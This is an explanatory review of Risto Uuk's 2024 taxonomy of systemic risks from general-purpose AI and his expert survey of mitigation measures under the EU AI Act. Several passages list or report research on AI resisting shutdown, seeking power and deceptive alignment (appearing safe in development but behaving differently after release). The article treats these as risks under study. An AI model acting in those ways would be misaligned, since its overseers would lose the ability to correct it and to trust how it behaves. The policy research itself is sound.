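# Risto Uuk's research on systemic risks from general-purpose AI

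## What does the AI Act mean by "systemic risk", and why did Uuk study it?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. It gives EU regulators power over the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and "systemic risk" is its term for the large-scale harms such models could cause. In November 2024 Risto Uuk, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, completed two papers on these risks, each with a different group of co-authors. One sorts the risks that academics have written about into 13 categories. The other reports what 76 experts thought of 27 measures AI companies could take. Both papers start from the Act's definition, and how useful they are to a regulator depends a good deal on how one reads that definition.

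### The definition

Most of the Act deals with AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the rules for a system depend on how it is used. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the trained networks inside many such products. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the Act's definitions, a model is general-purpose if it can competently do many distinct tasks and developers can build it into a variety of products. Large generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, are the typical case. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, explains that the rules apply to the model itself, however people use it. These rules bind any provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Star's *AI models with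 systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies affected.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk by three criteria, and a risk has to meet all of them.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Point 64 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever someone releases a more capable model. On a strict reading, a harm that any ordinary model could cause just as easily does not qualify, however severe it is.

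The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through harm to people's health and safety, their fundamental rights, public security or society at large. The definition emphasizes the market because the Act is single-market legislation. Read literally, it counts a public-health disaster because of the effect on the market. The Commission's shorter paraphrase, "risks of large-scale harm", omits that link. The Act's phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable" matters more, because it means a regulator does not have to wait for the harm to happen.

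Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer of a model through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them. Suppose a model explains how to attack a power grid when a user phrases the request in a certain way. Every product built on the model may inherit this weakness, and a company that fixes it in its own product does not fix it in the others. This is much of the reason for regulating the model as well as the products.

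### From models to risks

The Act specifies which models pose systemic risk in far more detail than which risks are systemic. Under *Article 51*, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In making that decision, the Commission can consider factors such as the number of users and the tools the model has access to.

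Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary steps of computer arithmetic. In 2024 the Commission estimated that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros. According to *Recital 111*, in the unofficial online edition of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the total includes computation used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further to adapt it before release.

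This is only a presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue at the same time that the model should not be in the class, according to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*. Under Recital 111, training compute is one relevant approximation of capability among others, and the threshold is expected to change as algorithms and hardware improve. As of July 2026 it was still 10^25. Because the threshold is a fixed number but the definition is relative, a model that crossed the threshold in 2024 may now be well behind the best and still fall under the presumption. Better algorithms may also let a newer model reach the same ability with less computation. The Commission can correct for both by amending the threshold or designating individual models.

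For the risks themselves, the main guide is a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and help readers interpret them without creating duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 110* begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then adds the dangers that "international approaches" have picked out:

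- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models that do not follow human intent;
- easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- offensive hacking;
- models that control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
- disinformation and damage to privacy;
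- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community.

The list is expressly open-ended, and it does not fit the definition neatly. Weak models can be biased too, so it is unclear in what sense discrimination is specific to the most advanced ones. One could answer that only the most capable models are used in enough products to discriminate across a whole society, but that argument depends more on reach than on capability. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) illustrated systemic risk with weapons development, loss of control, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale, but by March 2025 the same document mentioned only weapons and loss of control.

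artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties for providers of models in this class. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate EU-level systemic risks and their sources. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, including to providers of open-source models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

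### Other meanings of the term

Economists used "systemic risk" in a narrower sense long before the AI Act. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) notes that in finance the term usually means the collapse of a whole financial system through linked failures, but the paper does not adopt that meaning. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, uses the term in a third sense, for risks from the widespread deployment of AI.

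A leading model helping someone with little laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen is close to a textbook example of systemic risk under the AI Act. The risk depends on advanced capabilities, threatens public health, and could recur through any product that runs on the same model. Recital 110 names it almost directly. A financial regulator would not call it systemic, because it doesn't involve one institution's failure causing others to fail. It also doesn't fit the Safety Report's meaning, since the harm needs only one user and one model, rather than millions of people relying on AI.

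The meanings overlap. The chain reaction at the end of Recital 110 would be familiar to a central banker, and Uuk (2025) argued similarly in slides for a lecture, *Artificial Intelligence in Economic and Financial Policy Making*. He reasoned that once finance, healthcare and infrastructure depend on AI, several failures could combine and amplify one another until they reach a systemic level. In that argument, the danger comes from centralisation and connection, so even a fairly modest model could produce it.

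The taxonomy paper repeats the Act's definition word for word, then explains it as referring to "large-scale societal risks". This explanation is looser than the definition in Article 3 because it keeps the requirement of scale but drops the condition that the risk be specific to the most advanced models, and does not mention the value chain. A risk can therefore belong in the taxonomy even if Article 55 does not require providers to address it.

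### What the law left open in late 2024

When Uuk and his co-authors were writing, the Act had settled who would have duties but left much of what those duties involved to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers could follow to show compliance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the Code. In late 2024, the AI Office was running the drafting through four working groups, chaired by independent experts, with nearly 1,000 participants.

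Under Article 56, the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board "shall aim to ensure" that the Code covers certain issues, two of which concern systemic risk. One is what kinds of systemic risk there are at EU level and, where appropriate, what gives rise to them. The other is the measures and procedures for assessing and managing these risks, in proportion to their severity and probability. The word "taxonomy" comes from the European Commission's *Recital 116*, under which codes should "help to establish a risk taxonomy" and focus on specific measures for assessment and mitigation.

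Uuk's papers address these two gaps. The taxonomy responds to the request for types and sources of risk. Uuk and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to build one systematically for general-purpose AI. Some existing lists were narrower, some had no systematic method, and others mixed large-scale risks with smaller ones. The expert survey responds to the request for measures. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) noted that several organisations had proposed frameworks for reducing risk, but hardly anyone had assessed whether the proposals would work. The only earlier study of expert agreement they found covered artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a whole, not particular systemic risks, and collected ratings without reasons. Both papers mention the May 2025 deadline and are offered as material for the guidance due then.

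The two papers fill the gaps only partly. Under Article 56, measures should be proportionate to a risk's severity and probability, and neither paper estimates these. The taxonomy records what the literature contains, with no assessment of whether it is plausible. The survey covers whether a measure would reduce a risk, but not how large the risk is to begin with.

The legal question they addressed has not changed since. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, leaves the definition of systemic risk, the classification rules and the four duties unchanged. It rewrites only one paragraph of Article 56, on how the Commission assesses codes of practice, and removes the Commission's power to formally approve a code through an implementing act.

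### Uuk's position

Uuk is Head of European Policy and Research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He is also a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, where he studies how to assess and mitigate systemic risks from general-purpose AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk*. Many people who follow the Act know him from the EU AI Act Newsletter, which appears every two weeks and has more than 50,000 subscribers. He co-wrote *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper in *Ethics and Information Technology* on three common objections to the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival. He is also writing a book for Wiley with the Leuven philosopher Lode Lauwaert. Uuk announced it in October 2025 under the working title *The AI Safety Endgame*, and the institute now lists it as forthcoming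 under the title *The AI Endgame*.

Uuk's biography on the Future of Life Institute's website says he "contributed to shaping the general-purpose AI and systemic risk provisions" of the Act. This is his employer's account, and it does not specify which wording he affected. Still, he was both advocating for these rules and researching how to apply them. He continued to defend them in July 2025, as the Code was coming out, when he and Laura Caroli published an opinion piece urging the Commission to resist industry calls for delay.

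This interest does not make the findings wrong, but it matters most where the researchers had to use their own judgement, such as in choosing which measures to show the experts. The survey paper also ends by recommending binding rules, which the institute favours.

Most of Uuk's co-authors worked outside the institute. The taxonomy paper lists none of his seven co-authors there. One is listed as independent, and the others' affiliations include KU Leuven, Utrecht, Otago, Oxford, MIT and Google Research. Three of the survey paper's six authors, including Uuk, were at the institute, and the other three were at KU Leuven, Stanford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Stanford author, Rishi Bommasani, also helped draw up the Code of Practice. A footnote in the paper discloses this and states that the research began before that role and is unconnected to it.

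## How was the taxonomy made, and what does it contain?

Uuk and his seven co-authors wanted to know how academics describe the systemic risks of AI, so they did a systematic review. In this kind of literature review, researchers fix their search terms, databases and selection rules and report them so that others can check the work. Their search mostly met this standard. The way they derived categories from the papers was much looser, and most of the doubts about the taxonomy come from that step.

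### The search

Uuk and colleagues took their search terms from the AI Act and from a short, unstructured review of earlier papers on large-scale harm. One was *Governing General Purpose AI* by Maham and Küspert (2023), a policy brief that mapped systemic risks alongside unreliability and misuse. Each search paired a term for the technology with terms for the size of the harm, such as "existential" or "societal".

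In May 2024 they tested two ways of combining these words. The looser search returned any record that contained both "systemic" and "risk", for example, even if the words were far apart. The stricter one returned only records with a fixed phrase such as "systemic risk". Three reviewers read the titles of several hundred results from each search, newest first, to avoid relying on a database's undisclosed relevance ranking. They judged 13.4% of the looser search's results relevant (64 of 478) and 24.8% of the stricter search's (143 of 576), and kept the stricter one.

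The test measured how much irrelevant material each search returned, but could not measure how much relevant material it missed. A search for fixed phrases misses a paper that uses "risks to society" instead. The searches also used only three terms for the technology, "artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" and "general purpose AI", and left out "foundation model" and "large language model".

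The full search covered Web of Science and Scopus, which index academic work in most fields, and MyHein, part of the legal library HeinOnline. It found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract and settled disagreements by discussion. They then checked 112 documents in full and kept 86. Of the 26 they dropped, 16 did not discuss or describe risks, and four covered only smaller risks. The screening was careful, but Uuk and colleagues do not report how often the three researchers agreed before discussion, so it is hard to know how much the selection depended on who did the screening.

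Many of the 86 documents were not peer-reviewed. The researchers accepted this in order to capture more views in a young field. Fifty-two of the documents are from 2022 or earlier, so most were written before ChatGPT made general-purpose models familiar. The search did not require papers to be about general-purpose models. One article concerns the danger of finding an alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and another the risks of "low level narrow" AI. The taxonomy is therefore closer to a list of large-scale risks from AI in general, and the reader has to work out which of them a general-purpose model would create or worsen.

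### From 86 papers to 13 categories

Uuk and colleagues name thematic analysis as their approach and describe its procedure, in which researchers normally label passages of text one by one (coding) and then group the labels into themes. For the version they released, however, they did a "rapid review", going through the papers and noting the risks and sources they found. They promised full coding in the next version, along with several rounds of revision under an established method for building taxonomies.

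Uuk and colleagues posted the current version of the taxonomy on 24 November 2024. As of December 2026, there seems to be no later version or journal article. An undated notice for a later talk by Uuk, *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, still presents the taxonomy as "early findings", with the same numbers of papers, categories and sources.

So "systematic" describes how the researchers chose the papers. The categories are the judgement of eight well-informed people who had looked through the literature, and another team with the same 86 papers could reasonably have ended up with nine categories, or twenty. These are the 13, in alphabetical order, since the researchers did not rank them:

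| Risk category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Control | AI acts against human interests, because its goals differ from people's or because people can no longer stop or correct it |
| Democracy | Democratic processes weaken, and people lose trust in political and social institutions |
| Discrimination | AI creates or worsens bias and inequality on a large scale |
| Economy | Mass job losses, wider gaps in wealth, exploited workers or unstable financial markets |
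| Environment | Pollution and contributions to climate change |
| Fundamental rights | Widespread violation of human rights and freedoms |
| Governance | AI is too complex and changes too fast for regulators to oversee it |
| Harms to non-humans | Large-scale harm to animals, and the creation of AI that can suffer |
| Information | Large-scale effects on how people communicate and form beliefs |
| Irreversible change | Deep and lasting damage to social structures, culture and relationships |
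| Power | Those who own or control AI gain too much military, economic or political power |
| Security | Cyber warfare, arms races and instability between countries |
| Warfare | AI makes nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons more effective, or their failures worse |

Five of these categories (environment, governance, harms to non-humans, irreversible change and power) have no direct counterpart in Recital 110, the AI Act's list of examples of systemic risks. The taxonomy also has no category for major accidents, disruption of critical sectors or harm to public health, which the recital lists first. These appear only indirectly, for example in a source about AI that makes pathogens more lethal.

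### The 50 sources

A source of risk is a cause or contributing factor, as distinct from the harm itself. Uuk and colleagues list the sources alphabetically, which puts "advertising-driven models" next to "AI in totalitarian regimes". Sorted by kind, they look roughly like this:

- What models can do: persuade people, automate jobs, monitor a population, enhance pathogens.
- What models do badly: produce false information, repeat the bias in their training data, fall for inputs that someone designed to fool them.
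- Goals that diverge from people's: seeking power, or appearing safe during development and behaving differently after release (deceptive alignment).
- Competition and money: races between companies or states that lead them to neglect safety, winner-take-all markets, low-paid data labelling in poorer countries.
- Human reliance on AI: trusting a model's output without checking it, depending on one provider, using the same few models everywhere (algorithmic monoculture).
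- Harm that is hard to trace: damage that shows only after years, or that comes from several components with no clear culprit.
- Limits of governance: development that outpaces regulation, and AI that international law struggles to control.

The researchers' descriptions are detailed enough to trace how a source could lead to a risk, although they did not map sources to risks themselves. For example, instability in the financial system, a risk in the economy category, could arise if many banks and funds relied on the same few models for trading. The models would detect the same upward trend and buy into it, feeding a bubble. When one started to sell, the others would react to the falling price by selling too, faster than human traders could follow. Staff who had learned to trust the models would hesitate to override them, and the losses would reach pension funds and lenders that had never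 used AI.

Several of the listed sources appear in that chain, including algorithmic monoculture, high-speed operation, connected networks and automation bias. Only the losses at the end are the harm. One of the 86 documents, a 2019 article on finance by the legal scholar T.C.W. Lin, supports the general mechanism. Lin expected wider use of AI to amplify risks that come from size, speed and linkage. The practical reason for listing sources is that a regulator could step in at more than one point, for instance by limiting how many banks depend on one model.

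### Do systemic risks build up gradually?

Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source and usually build up over time, more like climate change than a sudden event. If they are right, incident reports will leave out much of the problem, because there may be no single incident to report.

Their main support seems to be a 2021 article by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha on harm to society as a whole. Smuha described how such harm can grow unopposed. Someone harmed by a flawed automated decision may lose too little to justify the cost of a legal challenge. When nobody brings one, the damage to equality or the rule of law builds up over thousands of cases. By the time it is visible, it may be impossible to establish what caused it.

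This is a convincing account of one route to harm, but it doesn't show that harm "usually" happens this way. Smuha's article supplies 15 of the 38 quotations about sources in the taxonomy's appendix, far more than any other work. A second paper quoted there mentions the "widespread, repetitive or accumulative character" of algorithmic systems, but the phrase is Smuha's and the paper is apparently citing her. The appendix also includes a passage about a "sudden discontinuity" in which artificial general intelligence rapidly becomes far more numerous or intelligent, so the literature contains both gradual and sudden accounts. Without a count of the papers on each side, it is unclear which is more common.

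*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) later added to the case for taking gradual harm seriously. In Bales's scenario, harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth make one another worse until together they amount to a catastrophe. He argues that this could happen, but his argument doesn't establish how often it does.

### How well the categories hold up

The researchers chose to stay neutral on plausibility, so they counted very different claims equally as things academics have written. The quotations on control include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning that an AI with a goal of self-preservation would resist attempts to shut it down, and a 2020 essay's prediction that an elite of engineered superhumans will rule over everyone else.

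There is also no count of papers per category, so readers can't tell whether a category rests on one paper or forty. "Harms to non-humans" may rest on very few, since only one of the 86 titles, on extending moral concern to more kinds of beings, clearly relates to it. The appendix's quotations about types of risk cover only control and democracy, so readers would have to go back to the papers to check the other 11 categories.

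Some entries overlap. Governance is on the list of risks and "rapid development outpacing regulation" is on the list of sources, but their descriptions are nearly the same. Weak oversight looks more like a cause of harm than a harm itself. Cyber warfare is listed under security, not warfare. "Irreversible change" is a property that many harms could have, including the collapse of a democracy.

At least five of the sources concern AI whose goals diverge from what people want: misaligned objectives, deceptive alignment, indifference to human values, power-seeking, and "evolutionary dynamics", in which AI develops its own motivations. One entry is labeled "limitations in model generative accuracy" but describes convincing deepfakes, which if anything suggest that the model is accurate. The totals of 13 and 50 are therefore not very useful as measurements. The full coding the researchers planned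 would probably have caught most of these problems.

### Two categories against the legal definition

Uuk and colleagues use a much looser idea of systemic risk than the Act, whose three criteria are advanced capabilities, market impact and spread along the value chain.

Most of the control category passes. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in one of the 86 papers, argues that an AI would probably need to make and carry out long-term plans to disempower humanity, and only advanced models could do that well. Losing control of such a model would clearly affect public safety, and therefore the market. A tendency to resist correction could also carry over into every product built on the model. But the category's source material is broader. The legal scholar M.U. Scherer, writing in 2016, included loss of control through a corrupted file or a security breach, which could happen to quite a simple machine.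 The risk might also not spread through the value chain if a model escapes control in the developer's laboratory before anyone has built a product on it.

Environment is much harder to fit. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, a paper for the 2026 FAccT conference, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that it qualifies because larger models generally use more energy and water, "reasoning" models use even more for each answer, and climate damage affects the European economy. Atoosa Kasirzadeh also co-wrote the taxonomy, so the paper is not an independent endorsement of its categories.

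On a strict reading, environmental harm probably doesn't qualify as a systemic risk. Its link to capabilities is weak, because emissions depend on how much computation a model needs and where the electricity comes from, and two equally capable models can differ greatly in both. Hacker and colleagues also don't explain how environmental damage would spread along the value chain. A company that builds a product on a model adds to electricity use, but it doesn't inherit a defect from the model.

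### The dispute over the definition

Hacker and colleagues think that the fault lies with the law. In their view the Act makes a "conceptual error" by building the choice of which models to regulate into the definition of the risk. Much depends on the word "specific", for which they set out three readings:

- A kind of risk counts only if less capable models do not pose it at all. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with disinformation or cyberattacks.
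- A risk counts if its level, meaning probability combined with severity, is much higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would count if those models gave an attacker considerably more help than older ones.
- A risk counts if it comes from any capability that the most advanced models have, even one that older models share, such as writing text.

They would prefer the broad reading, based on shared capabilities, but concede that the reading based on risk level fits the law best. The EU AI Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough to qualify. Recital 110 also describes systemic risks as increasing with "model capabilities and model reach", which suggests that systemic risk is a matter of degree.

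As a result, hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, may not count however much damage they do, because they tend to become rarer as models improve. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow argument for including them, which is that a better model's errors are more persuasive. Fake sexual images of real people may not count either. They are a serious harm, but they have little to do with advanced capability, and image models well behind the leaders have produced them. A model can also drop out of the class because a competitor released a better one, even though its own risks and users haven't changed.

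They also object to the "Union market" condition, because a narrow reading would limit it to commerce. They propose reading "market" to include the fundamental rights that EU law builds into it, and eventually deleting the condition. They cite the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which has the same legal basis but puts no such condition on systemic risk.

The best case for the narrower definition can start from reasons that Hacker and colleagues themselves accept as legitimate. It spares small companies heavy obligations, makes it clearer to providers what is covered, and lets a regulator with limited staff concentrate on the most likely sources of serious harm. Other laws also cover part of what it leaves out. A biased hiring program falls under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems whatever model it runs on, and the largest platforms have duties under the Digital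 Services Act. One could also argue that a provider required to assess every large social problem to which AI contributes may assess none of them well.

Hacker and colleagues reply that these are reasons to limit who has duties, and that the Act could do this openly, with thresholds for compute, capability or company size, while admitting that other models pose systemic risks too. They also note that many ordinary chatbot uses fall outside the high-risk rules. Separating who has duties from which models pose systemic risks would make the law easier to understand, but it wouldn't settle the practical disagreement over how many kinds of harm the few providers above the threshold should have to investigate. Whether someone accepts a short list or wants one closer to the taxonomy will depend on whether they trust other laws to catch discrimination and false information.

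### The AI Risk Repository

Uuk also worked on a larger project, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collected risks from existing frameworks in a public database. Its lead author, Peter Slattery, also co-authored the taxonomy. The first release, in August 2024, had about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The March 2026 version, published in the journal *Patterns*, has 1,725 categories from 74 frameworks.

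The repository covers AI risks of every size, so it cannot replace a list of systemic ones, but its method is more complete. Slattery and colleagues registered their protocol in advance and reported that the two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 records in a trial. They recorded each risk in its original wording, tried to fit it into an existing scheme, and revised the scheme until it could hold all the relevant risks. They classify causes separately from harms, by who or what caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release.

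The average framework covers only 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains, and just two documents deal with the welfare of AI systems, which the taxonomy includes under harms to non-humans. The repository lists "governance failure" and "competitive dynamics" as harms, much as the taxonomy lists governance as a risk, so full coding still leaves some overlap. Only one person coded each risk, nobody outside the team has tested whether others would sort the risks the same way, and the database has no estimates of likelihood or severity.

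## Which measures did the surveyed experts think would work?

For the survey paper, Uuk and colleagues asked specialists about 27 mitigation measures, which are steps a provider can take to make a risk less likely or less severe. Most respondents thought most of the measures would be effective, so the differences between measures are more informative than the high scores, although some of those differences are too small to mean much.

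### How the survey worked

The researchers collected measures from company policies, government guidance and academic papers. Unlike in the taxonomy, they set no fixed search terms and relied on their "expertise and subjective judgement". They asked, for example, whether a measure could plausibly reduce systemic risk and whether experts had recommended it for similar risks. In June 2024, 15 people at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in California, rated an early list of 37 measures. The researchers used those ratings and a workshop at the conference to settle on the final 27. A list built this way contains few measures that anyone would expect to fail, which probably explains some of the agreement among the surveyed experts.

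They then invited a purposive sample of 303 people, chosen for their expertise rather than at random, and 76 (25%) took part. About 41% of the respondents worked in academia, 40% at non-profits and 8% (six people) in industry. Twenty-nine specialised in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in CBRN risks and eight in critical infrastructure.

Respondents rated each measure against four risk areas taken from the AI Act:

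- disruption of critical sectors, such as digital infrastructure, including through cyberattacks;
- negative effects on democratic processes;
- CBRN risks and other serious risks to public health and safety;
- harmful bias and discrimination.

For each area, the experts rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the measure would effectively reduce the risk, or answered "I don't know" or "not feasible". They then chose the ten measures they thought would together reduce systemic risk most. They could also explain their answers in writing, and these comments ran to about 120 pages. The researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to help find patterns and shorten summaries, and checked the results themselves.

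All 76 people rated all four areas, so most of the ratings on CBRN risks came from people who specialise in other fields. Loss of control is not one of the four areas, even though Recital 110 names it and AI safety researchers were the largest group of respondents. The survey therefore has no direct ratings of which measures would prevent loss of control.

Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure, that the company carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Uuk and colleagues wanted opinions on the measures, separate from the problems of enforcing them.

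### The eight priority measures

The researchers used the results to choose eight measures to recommend. In the table, agreement combines "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree", and the last column is the share of respondents who picked the measure as one of their ten best.

| Measure | What the provider does | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement | In best ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party pre-deployment audits | Lets an outside body test a model and judge its safety before release | 62% (democracy) | 87% (CBRN) | 64% |
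| Incident reporting and security information sharing | Tells governments and others about harms, near misses and security threats | 70% (bias) | 91% (critical sectors and CBRN) | 55% |
| Whistleblower protections | Lets staff raise concerns without retaliation or restrictive agreements | 66% (democracy) | 75% (CBRN) | 54% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | Studies likely misuse and dangerous capabilities before release | 70% (democracy) | 86% (CBRN) | 53% |
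| Risk-focused governance | Sets up bodies such as a board risk committee and an internal audit team | 59% (democracy) | 79% (CBRN) | 49% |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | Halts development or deployment if a model crosses a red line set by a third party | 51% (democracy) | 78% (CBRN) | 45% |
| External assessment of testing | Has an outside firm check how the company tests for dangerous capabilities | 63% (democracy) | 83% (CBRN) | 45% |
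| Input and output filtering | Monitors what users ask and what the model produces for dangerous content | 51% (democracy) | 84% (CBRN) | 42% |

Every measure in the table scored highest on CBRN risks, although incident reporting scored equally high on critical sectors. All but incident reporting scored lowest on democracy. In the case of filtering, a possible reason is that a viral genome sequence is much easier to identify than a political message, among millions, that damages an election. The gap between risk areas is even wider for some measures that didn't make the list. Restricting risky capabilities, such as a model's ability to browse the web or pursue long tasks by itself, had 75% agreement on CBRN risks and 33% on bias. A regulator worried mainly about discrimination would therefore choose differently, since the top measure in that area was giving vetted outside researchers deeper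 access to models (80%), which is not one of the eight.

### Reasons and doubts

Many respondents compared incident reporting with the systems used in aviation. Several wanted companies to quickly report near misses as well as actual harm. One worried that recipients would get more reports than they could handle.

Respondents valued third-party audits because an outsider has less reason to overlook a problem. They also pointed out that there were no standard methods for evaluating models, that auditors had to be expert and independent, and that an audit before release could miss risks that develop slowly. If systemic risks build up gradually, as the taxonomy suggests, that last point is a serious weakness in the measure that most respondents chose.

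Several respondents thought the value of a risk assessment depended heavily on who carried it out, because a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to find it safe. Uuk and colleagues conclude that experts consider external scrutiny more effective than measures that rely only on a provider's internal processes.

The comments support this conclusion better than the ratings do. Agreement was about as high for pre-deployment risk assessments as for third-party audits: 82% against 79% on critical sectors, 70% against 62% on democracy, and within a point or so in the other two areas. But when respondents could choose only ten measures, 64% chose third-party audits and 53% chose risk assessments. They seem to have thought that both would help, but that audits were more essential.

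### The measures that scored lowest

The experts gave the least support to unlearning, which means removing a specific ability, such as pathogen design, from a trained model. Agreement that it would work ranged from 50% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to 16% for risks to democracy, and only 9% of respondents put it among their ten best measures. Respondents thought the techniques were immature and that users might be able to recover the removed abilities. Some also doubted that unlearning could work on something as diffuse as bias, because the relevant knowledge is mixed in with everything else in the model.

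Harmlessness training did little better, with 37% to 51% agreement. It uses human feedback and similar methods to teach a model not to behave unsafely, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all using it by then. Pre-registration, in which a company tells a government before it trains a very large model, had 32% to 46% agreement. Registration doesn't make a model safer unless someone acts on the information, which may explain the low agreement.

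Respondents expected safety drills to help with sudden emergencies, and about 64% agreed that drills would reduce disruption to critical sectors. But just 16% put them among their ten best measures, perhaps because there is no obvious way to rehearse a slow decline in public trust.

The result for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, needs more caution. The paper describes both safety cases and "transparent governance structures", in identical words, as telling a regulator how the company makes high-stakes decisions. This is probably a copying error, but if respondents saw the same text, their ratings are weak evidence of what they thought about safety cases.

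### How firm is the ranking?

Uuk and colleagues single out incident reporting, third-party audits and pre-deployment risk assessments because agreement exceeded 60% in all four risk areas and more than 40% of respondents put each one in their top ten. Three other measures also meet both thresholds. Whistleblower protections had 66% to 75% agreement, and 54% of respondents put them in their top ten, slightly more than chose risk assessments. External assessment of testing had 63% to 83% agreement and was chosen by 45%. Devoting a significant share of staff and computing power to safety had 62% to 79% agreement and was chosen by 41%, but it is not among the eight measures.

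A better argument for the same three is that they have the highest agreement of all 27 measures when averaged over the four areas, at about 81%, 79% and 77%. But deeper access for vetted researchers averages 76% and external assessment 75%, so there is no clear gap after third place.

The cut-off for the eight recommended measures is even weaker. The stated criteria are more than 50% agreement in every area and a place in more than 40% of the experts' best tens. Safety spending and the staged release of powerful models meet both criteria, but the researchers left them out. Each appeared in 31 experts' best tens, only one fewer than filtering, which was recommended. The 40% threshold is also low, since each measure would have averaged 37% if everyone had picked ten of the 27 at random.

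The sample is small enough for chance to affect the results. If 76 people were randomly sampled from a large population and 60% of them agreed, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 76), or about 11 percentage points, giving a range of 49% to 71%. Since the sample wasn't random, this range is only a rough guide, and it doesn't account for any bias in who was invited and who replied.

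The mix of specialists also affected the order. The published breakdown implies that about 22 of the 29 AI safety experts chose third-party audits, compared with 27 of the other 47 respondents. For incident reporting, the figures are about 20 of 29 and 22 of 47. Without the safety specialists, audits would still rank first, but only narrowly. The gap between the top measures and the bottom ones, such as unlearning, is much too large for these effects to reverse.

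### Feasible, effective and worth doing

According to the paper, at least 91% of experts thought each measure was technically feasible. No more than about 9% answered "not feasible" for any measure, and the researchers counted every other answer as a vote for feasibility, including "I don't know". For unlearning, the reported 92% feasibility therefore includes the 25% to 30% of respondents, depending on the risk area, who chose "I don't know".

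The percentages don't seem to be shares of people either, since one person out of 76 is 1.3% and two of the measures are listed at 0.7%. The researchers probably pooled the ratings from all four risk areas. Only 24 people commented on feasibility, and several were sceptical, for instance about whether anyone can forecast a model's risks before training it. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that these comments may not represent the whole group and may differ from the percentages.

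The researchers also acknowledge that their survey assumed good enforcement and may have overestimated the measures' practical effect. Some respondents objected that a measure's success depended on large "ifs". I think this assumption favours some measures more than others. A capable, independent auditor with proper access is very likely to find problems, but such auditors are hard to create, while filtering depends less on outside institutions.

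Uuk and colleagues warn that experts who agreed a measure would reduce risk were not necessarily endorsing it, because the survey did not ask about costs or side effects. Someone could believe that halting development at a red line would reduce CBRN risks and still oppose it. Yet the paper recommends that regulation mandate independent audits and incident reporting. That may be good policy, but recommending it requires a judgement about costs, which the survey did not ask experts to make.

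Finally, the ratings do not measure the size of an effect. A respondent could tick "strongly agree" whether they expected a measure to cut a risk by a tenth or to nearly eliminate it.

### Earlier and later surveys

The study was modelled on a 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts about 50 practices for companies trying to build AGI, and 51 of the experts replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice. Agreement was 98% for both pre-deployment risk assessments and third-party audits. Pre-registration of training runs was among the less popular practices, as it was again in 2024.

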